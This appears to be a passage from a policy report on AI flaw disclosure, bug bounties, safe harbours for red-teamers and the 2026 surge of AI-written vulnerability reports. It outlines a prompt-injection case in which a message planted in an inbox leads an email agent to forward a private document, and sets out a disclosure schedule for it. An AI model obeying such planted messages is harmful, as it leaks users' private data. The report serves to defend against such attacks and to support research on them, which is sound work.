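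The companies that did mention AI were much more willing to accept some flaws than others.

| Flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its outputs | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

Companies gave several reasons for these exclusions. Eight wanted more evidence of a security impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model. Five excluded flaws that people couldn't reproduce reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible.

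These are decent reasons not to pay a bounty for every strange answer. But Piao and colleagues calculated that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the public incidents involving these companies, while only 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. A contributor who finds one will usually have to either publish it or drop it. Eight companies had a separate channel for reporting AI problems, such as an email address or a form, but offered no reward.

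The study probably overstates how closed the companies are. It couldn't measure private programmes, and some companies accept reports of AI flaws that their policies don't cover. For example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor fixed a prompt injection even though its policy didn't mention AI. The data also end in August 2025, and Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks.

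### Legal safe harbours

Testing an AI system can break its terms of service, and in the US it may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people under that law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is less clear how it applies to someone who tests a chatbot for discrimination rather than for a security flaw.

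A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its testing rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18 per cent of the others. Many of the 264 companies they studied had no policy at all, so only about one in five offered a safe harbour.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research on its AI systems as authorised and to take no legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. Authorisation makes it much harder to accuse a contributor of unauthorised access.

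The protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose the agent in the example belongs to a small software company, runs on a large developer's model and reads mail on a third company's servers. If only the small company has adopted the safe harbour, it can authorise tests of its agent and must support the contributor if one of the other companies sues over those tests. But it can't stop the model developer from closing her account.

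Losing an account may worry an AI red-teamer more than a lawsuit, since it ends her research immediately. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed legal protection from lawsuits for good-faith researchers, along with technical protection from account suspension. The technical protection could involve, for instance, letting independent bodies such as universities help decide who gets access, and giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Somebody has to check applicants, because a criminal can also claim to be doing research, but strict checks could exclude people without a university or an employer behind them.

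*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes a standard form for AI flaw reports and disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and include a safe harbour. It also calls for a shared system that passes each report to everyone the flaw affects. In the example, the contributor would send one report, which would reach the small company, the model developer and other developers whose models had the same weakness.

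This would save her time and probably get more systems fixed. It would also give her attack to many more companies that could train on it, so any limits she had agreed with the first company would have to bind the others.

Companies also gain from offering protection, because it can help them learn about flaws before the public does. Transluce may publish a flaw without first warning the developer if the developer offers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers.

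### A disclosure schedule for one finding

The schedule below applies these ideas to the agent that forwards a private document. The 60-day limit on secrecy comes from Transluce's policy for security flaws. The 15-day limit for a first reply and the 30 days between a fix and full publication come from Anthropic's new timelines. The other dates are suggestions.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The contributor submits her report. The programme confirms that it authorised her tests and asks what name to credit. |
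| 8 March | The programme gives its verdict. If it rejects the report, she may publish from 22 March. |
| 16 March | If nobody has replied, she takes the report to an outside coordinator. |
| 10 April | The company fixes the agent and publishes a short notice that credits her. |
| 30 April | This is the deadline for the notice, even without a fix, unless she agrees to an extension. |
| 10 May | She may publish the full details, but leaves out any wording that still works on other companies' agents. |
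| 1 March, a year later | The attack goes into an open dataset if she has agreed and the fix still holds. |

If a red-teamer has the right to publish a report after the company rejects it, the company can't call a flaw out of scope and still demand silence. If the company thinks publication would be dangerous, it can accept the report and pay for it.

If criminals start using the attack on 20 March, the company should warn users within seven days instead of waiting for April. Anthropic uses the same limit for flaws under active attack. The company can tell users to switch off the agent's access to email without explaining how the attack works.

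The company may also find that it can block her exact message but not every similar one. In that case it should publish the notice by 30 April and admit that the fix is partial. The notice could warn that a planted message can make the agent disclose documents, but it shouldn't mention office notices, because this would give away most of her technique. She can still show a prospective employer the notice with her name on it, and the programme can confirm privately that she found the flaw.

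## Keeping entry open to newcomers while filtering machine-written reports

Better disclosure terms help only people whose reports somebody reads. In 2026 several well-known bug bounties stopped paying or stopped accepting reports from strangers. Most blamed a surge in reports that AI tools had made easier to write but no easier to check. Newcomers may therefore stay away for reasons unrelated to the use of reports to train automated attackers. Some programmes shut them out, and AI tools now find the easy flaws that beginners used to learn on.

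### What programmes changed in 2026

The open-source program curl, which transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, ended its bug bounty on 31 January, having paid contributors more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, explains in *The pressure* and earlier posts that more than 15 per cent of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5 per cent did in 2025. Disproving the rest wore out a small team. Stenberg hoped that without rewards people would have no reason to send made-up reports.

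Stenberg also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which turned out to be a mistake, partly because his team couldn't publish invalid reports there or label the AI-written ones. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the flood had "dried out substantially" by then, but he couldn't tell whether this was because curl had stopped paying or because it had changed platforms.

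Curl then began receiving good reports again. By May it was getting more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarises another of Stenberg's posts, puts the confirmed share back at 15 to 16 per cent, with signs of AI in nearly every report. Twice as many reports and three times the confirmed share would mean at least six times as many real flaws as in 2025. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities.

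Curl ended its bug bounty because of bad AI-written reports, a month or two before AI-written reports became useful. Since then, the team has struggled to confirm and fix the real flaws people report. Filtering out bad reports does little to help a team that receives more valid reports than it can handle.

Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, received a smaller surge of reports. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) counts just over 30 in the month to 15 January, more than the team could handle. The team began to require a minimum HackerOne score from reporters, though newcomers could still send a few reports. From 19 February, newcomers could no longer send any through HackerOne and had to contact the team on the chat service Slack. Elastic estimates that a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes per report, so 30 reports would take 15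 to 30 hours. That much work might burden a small open-source team, though it would hardly be noticeable at a large company.

Google tightened its open-source programme in two steps. In March it asked only for stronger proof, according to its statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), though the headline implies that it turned AI-written reports away. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products until 2027 because the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, according to Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and promises news of a redesigned programme in early 2027. It had spent much of the year praising AI for finding bugs, as Keverenge notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs.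 Now it has too many reports* (2026).

Intel is a weaker example. It had paid up to $100,000 for a flaw, but in September it appeared to have suspended its rewards and opened an unpaid reporting programme on Intigriti. *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* (Downing, 2026) reports that Intel gave no reason. *Intel hat Belohnungsprogramm für Fund von Sicherheitslücken offenbar eingefroren* (Westphal, 2026) suggests that AI-written reports may have overwhelmed the company, but calls this speculation.

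GitHub has kept its bug bounty open, but since 27 July its public programme has paid less than half of what invited contributors get. People without a high enough HackerOne score may submit only a few reports. GitHub (2023) had already published criteria for joining the invited tier, but the gap in pay now matters much more.

The platforms also changed their rules. Between July and September, HackerOne began requiring an identity check before anyone could report to a paid programme, and began letting AI agents close clear-cut reports. Bugcrowd checks a contributor's identity after ten invalid reports, and may suspend an account for 30 days if ten in a row are invalid and came from unchecked AI output. Intigriti has also changed its identity checks for public programmes. The curl project had been complaining about AI-written reports for more than a year before January 2026, so Lee is too precise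 in calling that month the end of a "human-only" era.

Most of these restrictions affect people who look for flaws in ordinary software, especially open-source code that anyone can scan. Google's suspension doesn't cover its separate AI programme. Contests are also easier to keep open, because software scores most attempts and nobody has to read the failed ones. The risk to AI red-teaming is therefore mostly indirect. Many people who attack agents also hunt ordinary bugs, and the restrictions may keep future agent testers from ever getting that practice.

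### Reputation thresholds and invitation-only tiers

HackerOne's Signal score is the average number of reputation points a contributor has earned per report. Someone with one valid report (plus seven) and one invalid report (minus five) has a Signal of 1.0, the minimum for Node.js. To meet that minimum, at least half of a contributor's reports must be valid if the rest are invalid. Some rejected reports carry no penalty, so the required share can be a little lower, but only about a quarter of all reports on HackerOne were valid in March.

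GitHub relies on a HackerOne rule that gives newcomers, who have no average yet, up to four trial reports. If each report independently has a 25 per cent chance of being valid, a newcomer who uses all four has a 68 per cent chance of at least one success. If automated tools find half of the newcomer's valid flaws first, that chance drops to 41 per cent. The limit can therefore be quite harsh once machines have taken the easy flaws.

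She gets the seven points only when the company fixes the flaw, so she could use up her four reports in a week and then wait two months for a score.

Thresholds stop people who send hundreds of bad reports from one account, but they don't distinguish people from machines. XBOW's automated tester, which topped HackerOne's US leaderboard, would presumably pass any threshold. The Melbourne lawyer who did best on Gray Swan's original Arena might have no score at all.

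Adding an invitation-only tier to a public programme keeps entry open to newcomers but reserves higher pay for people who have already reported valid flaws. GitHub invites anyone who has reported one critical flaw, two high-severity ones, four medium or seven low. Seven low-severity findings earn $1,750 in the public programme and would earn $7,000 in the invited one. But GitHub publishes its criteria and describes the public programme as a feeder for the invited one, so beginners can work towards an invitation. They couldn't do that if invitations came through private contacts.

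### Identity checks and deposits

An identity check ties an account to one real person, which makes it harder to run a dozen accounts or come back after a ban. It doesn't stop someone from sending a hundred unchecked reports under their own name, and reputation limits deal with that better.

The identity check could exclude people who lack an accepted document or work under a pseudonym. It could also deter people who fear that a company will sue them or that their employer will object. HackerOne leaves its unpaid disclosure programmes open to everyone, so these people can still report flaws there, but without pay. Since a platform usually needs tax details before it pays anyone, it could let newcomers send two or three reports first and check their identity when one succeeds, without having to share their names with the programme.

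A deposit that is returned only if the report is valid can discourage people from submitting unchecked AI output while still leaving beginners a profit. Suppose a programme pays $250 for a minor flaw and takes a $20 deposit. A beginner who is right a quarter of the time can expect to make $47.50 per report, while someone whose unchecked AI output is right one time in 20 can expect to lose $6.50.

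But a $20 deposit is a day's wages in some countries, and an honest beginner could lose $80 before her first success. curl decided against a fee because international payments and refunds would create work and the fee would put off some people with real findings. curl also no longer pays rewards, so contributors would have nothing to offset a fee. A programme could refund honest mistakes, but deciding which mistakes are honest would use up the time the deposit was meant to save.

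### Requiring proof that an attack works

Requiring proof moves work from the company to the contributor. Under the stricter rules that GitHub introduced earlier in 2026, a report must include a working demonstration of real harm, and a claim that a flaw "could lead to" something counts as incomplete. GitHub allows contributors to use AI as long as they have checked the result. Requiring proof is probably the fairest filter, because it depends on the quality of the report rather than on who submitted it.

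Requiring a demonstration still excludes some useful people. A speaker of a minority language may recognise a coded threat in a model's answer without knowing how to build a demonstration around it. A programme could accept a record of the conversation from her and have a staff member build the demonstration.

Chance is a bigger problem when testing reports on AI systems than on ordinary software. OpenAI requires attacks on agents to work at least half the time. If an attack works 60 per cent of the time and an analyst tries it ten times, there is about a one in six chance that it will succeed fewer than five times and the analyst will reject a valid report. A few such mistakes would hurt a newcomer who has only four trial reports, so a programme should run more tries when the result is close.

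A programme can reject a proven attack because its rules put the attack out of scope. GitHub treats prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the hostile content to an AI tool. In the example of the agent that forwards a private document, the user never chose the planted message but did tell the agent to read the inbox, so the rule could be read either way. A beginner could do everything right and still have the report rejected, so AI programmes should publish examples of what they will accept.

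### How many valid reports automated triage could lose

Elastic, which makes search and security software, received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Its triage agent assesses each report in eight stages, and a second AI review then challenges the result. For about 30 per cent of reports, the system goes on to try to reproduce the flaw automatically. The whole process costs about $2 for a typical report.

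The agent agreed with people on 85 per cent of the 764 past reports that Elastic tested it on. If 15 per cent of those reports were valid, as at curl, a program that rejected every report would have agreed with people just as often. The share of valid reports that the agent rejects matters more to newcomers, but Elastic doesn't give it.

Elastic's other figures allow a rough estimate of the missing number, which depends on how many reports the agent accepts. On a sample of 300 reports, the agent was 84 per cent accurate, and people had accepted 68 per cent of the reports it accepted. The table shows the results per 100 reports.

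| Accepted by the agent | Rightly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Share of valid reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 41% |
| 30 | 20.4 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 24% |
| 40 | 27.2 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 11% |

Elastic says the agent rejects roughly 70 per cent of reports at the analysis stage, so the middle row is the best guess. This guess depends on the 70 per cent also applying to the sample, but Elastic selected the sample to cover different kinds of report and has improved the agent since.

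Suppose a programme receives 300 reports a year from first-time contributors, one each, and 45 are valid. If the agent is wrong as often with newcomers as with everyone else, and nobody checks its rejections, the programme loses about 11 of the 45 valid reports. In the other rows, the losses are 5 and 19. At Elastic a person makes every final decision, so the loss should be smaller. If engineers catch half of the wrong rejections, five or six valid first reports a year would still be lost.

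The agent may be harder on beginners. Early on it was too sceptical of reports about cross-site scripting, a common web flaw that many people learn first, and it requires more evidence in categories where few past reports were valid. But Elastic also tells it to ignore the severity that reporters claim, which should help someone who describes a real flaw in plain words.

HackerOne's own AI screens the reports before Elastic's agent sees them, so a newcomer's report has to pass both. Across HackerOne, agents process close to half of all reports. Lee says they are at least as accurate as human analysts on simple verdicts, but he gives no error rate. Half of March's volume is about 23,500 reports. If 1 per cent of those were valid reports that an agent wrongly closed, HackerOne would lose 235 of them in a month.

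If a contributor comments on an automatically closed report, a person reviews it. This is a good safeguard for people who know about it, but a beginner is likely to assume that the verdict is right, so the closure message should begin by explaining how to get a human review. Programmes should also have people recheck a random sample of newcomers' closed reports. If they check 300 and find no valid ones, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent.

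### Where beginners used to start

Beginners often earned their first payment by reporting a simple flaw. Companies paid modest sums for such flaws, which in effect also funded beginners' training. Several companies have now cut these payments. GitHub rewards low-risk findings with branded merchandise if they lead to a fix, and it closes reports about common minor issues such as missing security headers. Closing these reports may also lower the contributor's HackerOne score.

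Google changed its Android and Chrome rewards in the spring. The new rules favour flaws that automated tools struggle to find and adjust pay for simpler reports, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google's explanation that AI has made it much easier to find variants of known problems. The change is a sensible way to spend a security budget, but many people learn by looking for variants of bugs that others have found.

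Bugcrowd forbids people to use automation to claim common kinds of flaw when a programme launches, before they have shown any impact. This helps a little, because otherwise whoever had the fastest script could claim every simple flaw within minutes.

AI tools also bring in newcomers, as they probably did at Wordfence. Some will learn from the tools, much as earlier beginners learned from scanners. Others may only pass on the tools' output, and they won't help much in finding what the tools miss. A programme can tell the two groups apart by asking first-time contributors to explain in a short call why their attack works.

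### Training new red-teamers

*Practice arenas* require the least work from analysts. Software scores each attempt, so even a thousand beginners add very little, and a failed attempt doesn't hurt their reputation. But arenas don't teach people to notice failures that nobody has listed.

Google also offers lessons through its Bug Hunter University, according to ITPro's *Google launches new bug bounty platform*. Google's *Found a security vulnerability?* points newcomers to past reports by other contributors, which teach them what a convincing report looks like.

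Mentoring teaches judgement better than examples do, because a mentor can explain why a report failed. But mentors have a reason to withhold their best techniques from people who will soon compete with them. A programme should pay mentors by the hour, and could have them teach using flaws it has already fixed.

Contests that ban AI give beginners a fairer chance and help measure whether people and machines share blind spots. The ban is almost impossible to enforce online. At a live event the organisers can supply the computers, but then only people who can travel can take part. Contests that ban AI also don't train people to work with it, as most of them will.

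A newcomer quota sets aside some triage time for people without a score. A team that has 40 hours a week and spends 45 minutes on each report can check about 53 a week. If it reserves a tenth of its time, it can read five reports from newcomers each week, or 260 a year. If 25 per cent of those are valid, that is 65 valid reports a year. When more than five arrive in a week, the team should pick at random, because taking them in order of arrival favours scripted submissions.

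*Paid apprenticeships* suit people who can't afford months of unpaid searching. Apprentices could reproduce incoming reports under supervision, which would also shorten the queue. But this would let apprentices see unfixed flaws, and a HackerOne employee has already misused that kind of access, so they should start with old reports and gain access gradually. Apprenticeships cost far more per person than the other routes, so they make most sense for the languages and specialist subjects where automated attackers miss the most flaws.

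A programme can also keep its automated attacker away from some targets so that beginners have something to find. A retired model is safer for this than a live product, whose users would be exposed to flaws the company could have fixed. The company already knows many of the retired model's weaknesses, and can pay a small fixed sum for each one a beginner finds without help. Contributors' own AI tools would still find some of them, so the company should pay for an explanation of each attack as well as the attack itself.

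### Evidence from hiring

Some contributors do move into steady work. Google said in 2021 that almost 20 bug hunters had joined the team that runs its rewards, according to Security Magazine. That was about 1 per cent of the 2,022 researchers Google had rewarded by then. Joey Melo's job at Pangea and Gray Swan's faster interviews for its top ten contestants are smaller examples.

These cases show that companies use bounties and contests to spot talent, but not that the contests created it. The winners may have been skilled already and might have found similar jobs anyway. Hiring also takes people out of the open pool, though they continue to test systems. A contest that helps its top ten may do nothing for the person in 200th place who would have improved with some coaching.

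A training programme with more applicants than places could measure its effect by admitting applicants at random. With 100 people admitted and 100 not, it could usually detect a rise from 10 to 25 per cent in the share who have a valid finding during the following year. It should also count findings on other platforms, or it will treat people who went elsewhere as failures.

For a programme with little money, a small newcomer quota and a practice arena built on a retired model are probably the best start. The arena gives people a place to fail, and the quota ensures that somebody reads their first real report.

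### Signs that a filter is hurting recruitment

A programme should record what its filters do to first-time contributors separately from everyone else. Several patterns ought to worry it.

- Valid reports from newcomers fall while valid reports from established contributors hold steady. If both fall, the filter may not be the cause.
- The valid share among newcomers jumps, say from 25 to 60 per cent, while their number of valid reports falls. The filter is then removing good reports along with the bad.
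- People often overturn automatic closures when contributors object, but newcomers rarely object.
- Many people begin the identity check and give up, especially if most of them come from a few countries.
- Newcomers use up their trial reports while they wait for a verdict on the first one.
- Nobody has moved from the public programme to the invited one in the past year.
- Flaws that the programme rejected or never read turn up in public posts or in other companies' programmes.

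If several of these appear soon after a rule changes, the programme can suspend the rule for a random half of new accounts and compare the two halves after three months. It should count both the extra triage hours and the extra valid findings, since a filter that loses two valid reports a year but saves 500 hours may be worth keeping.
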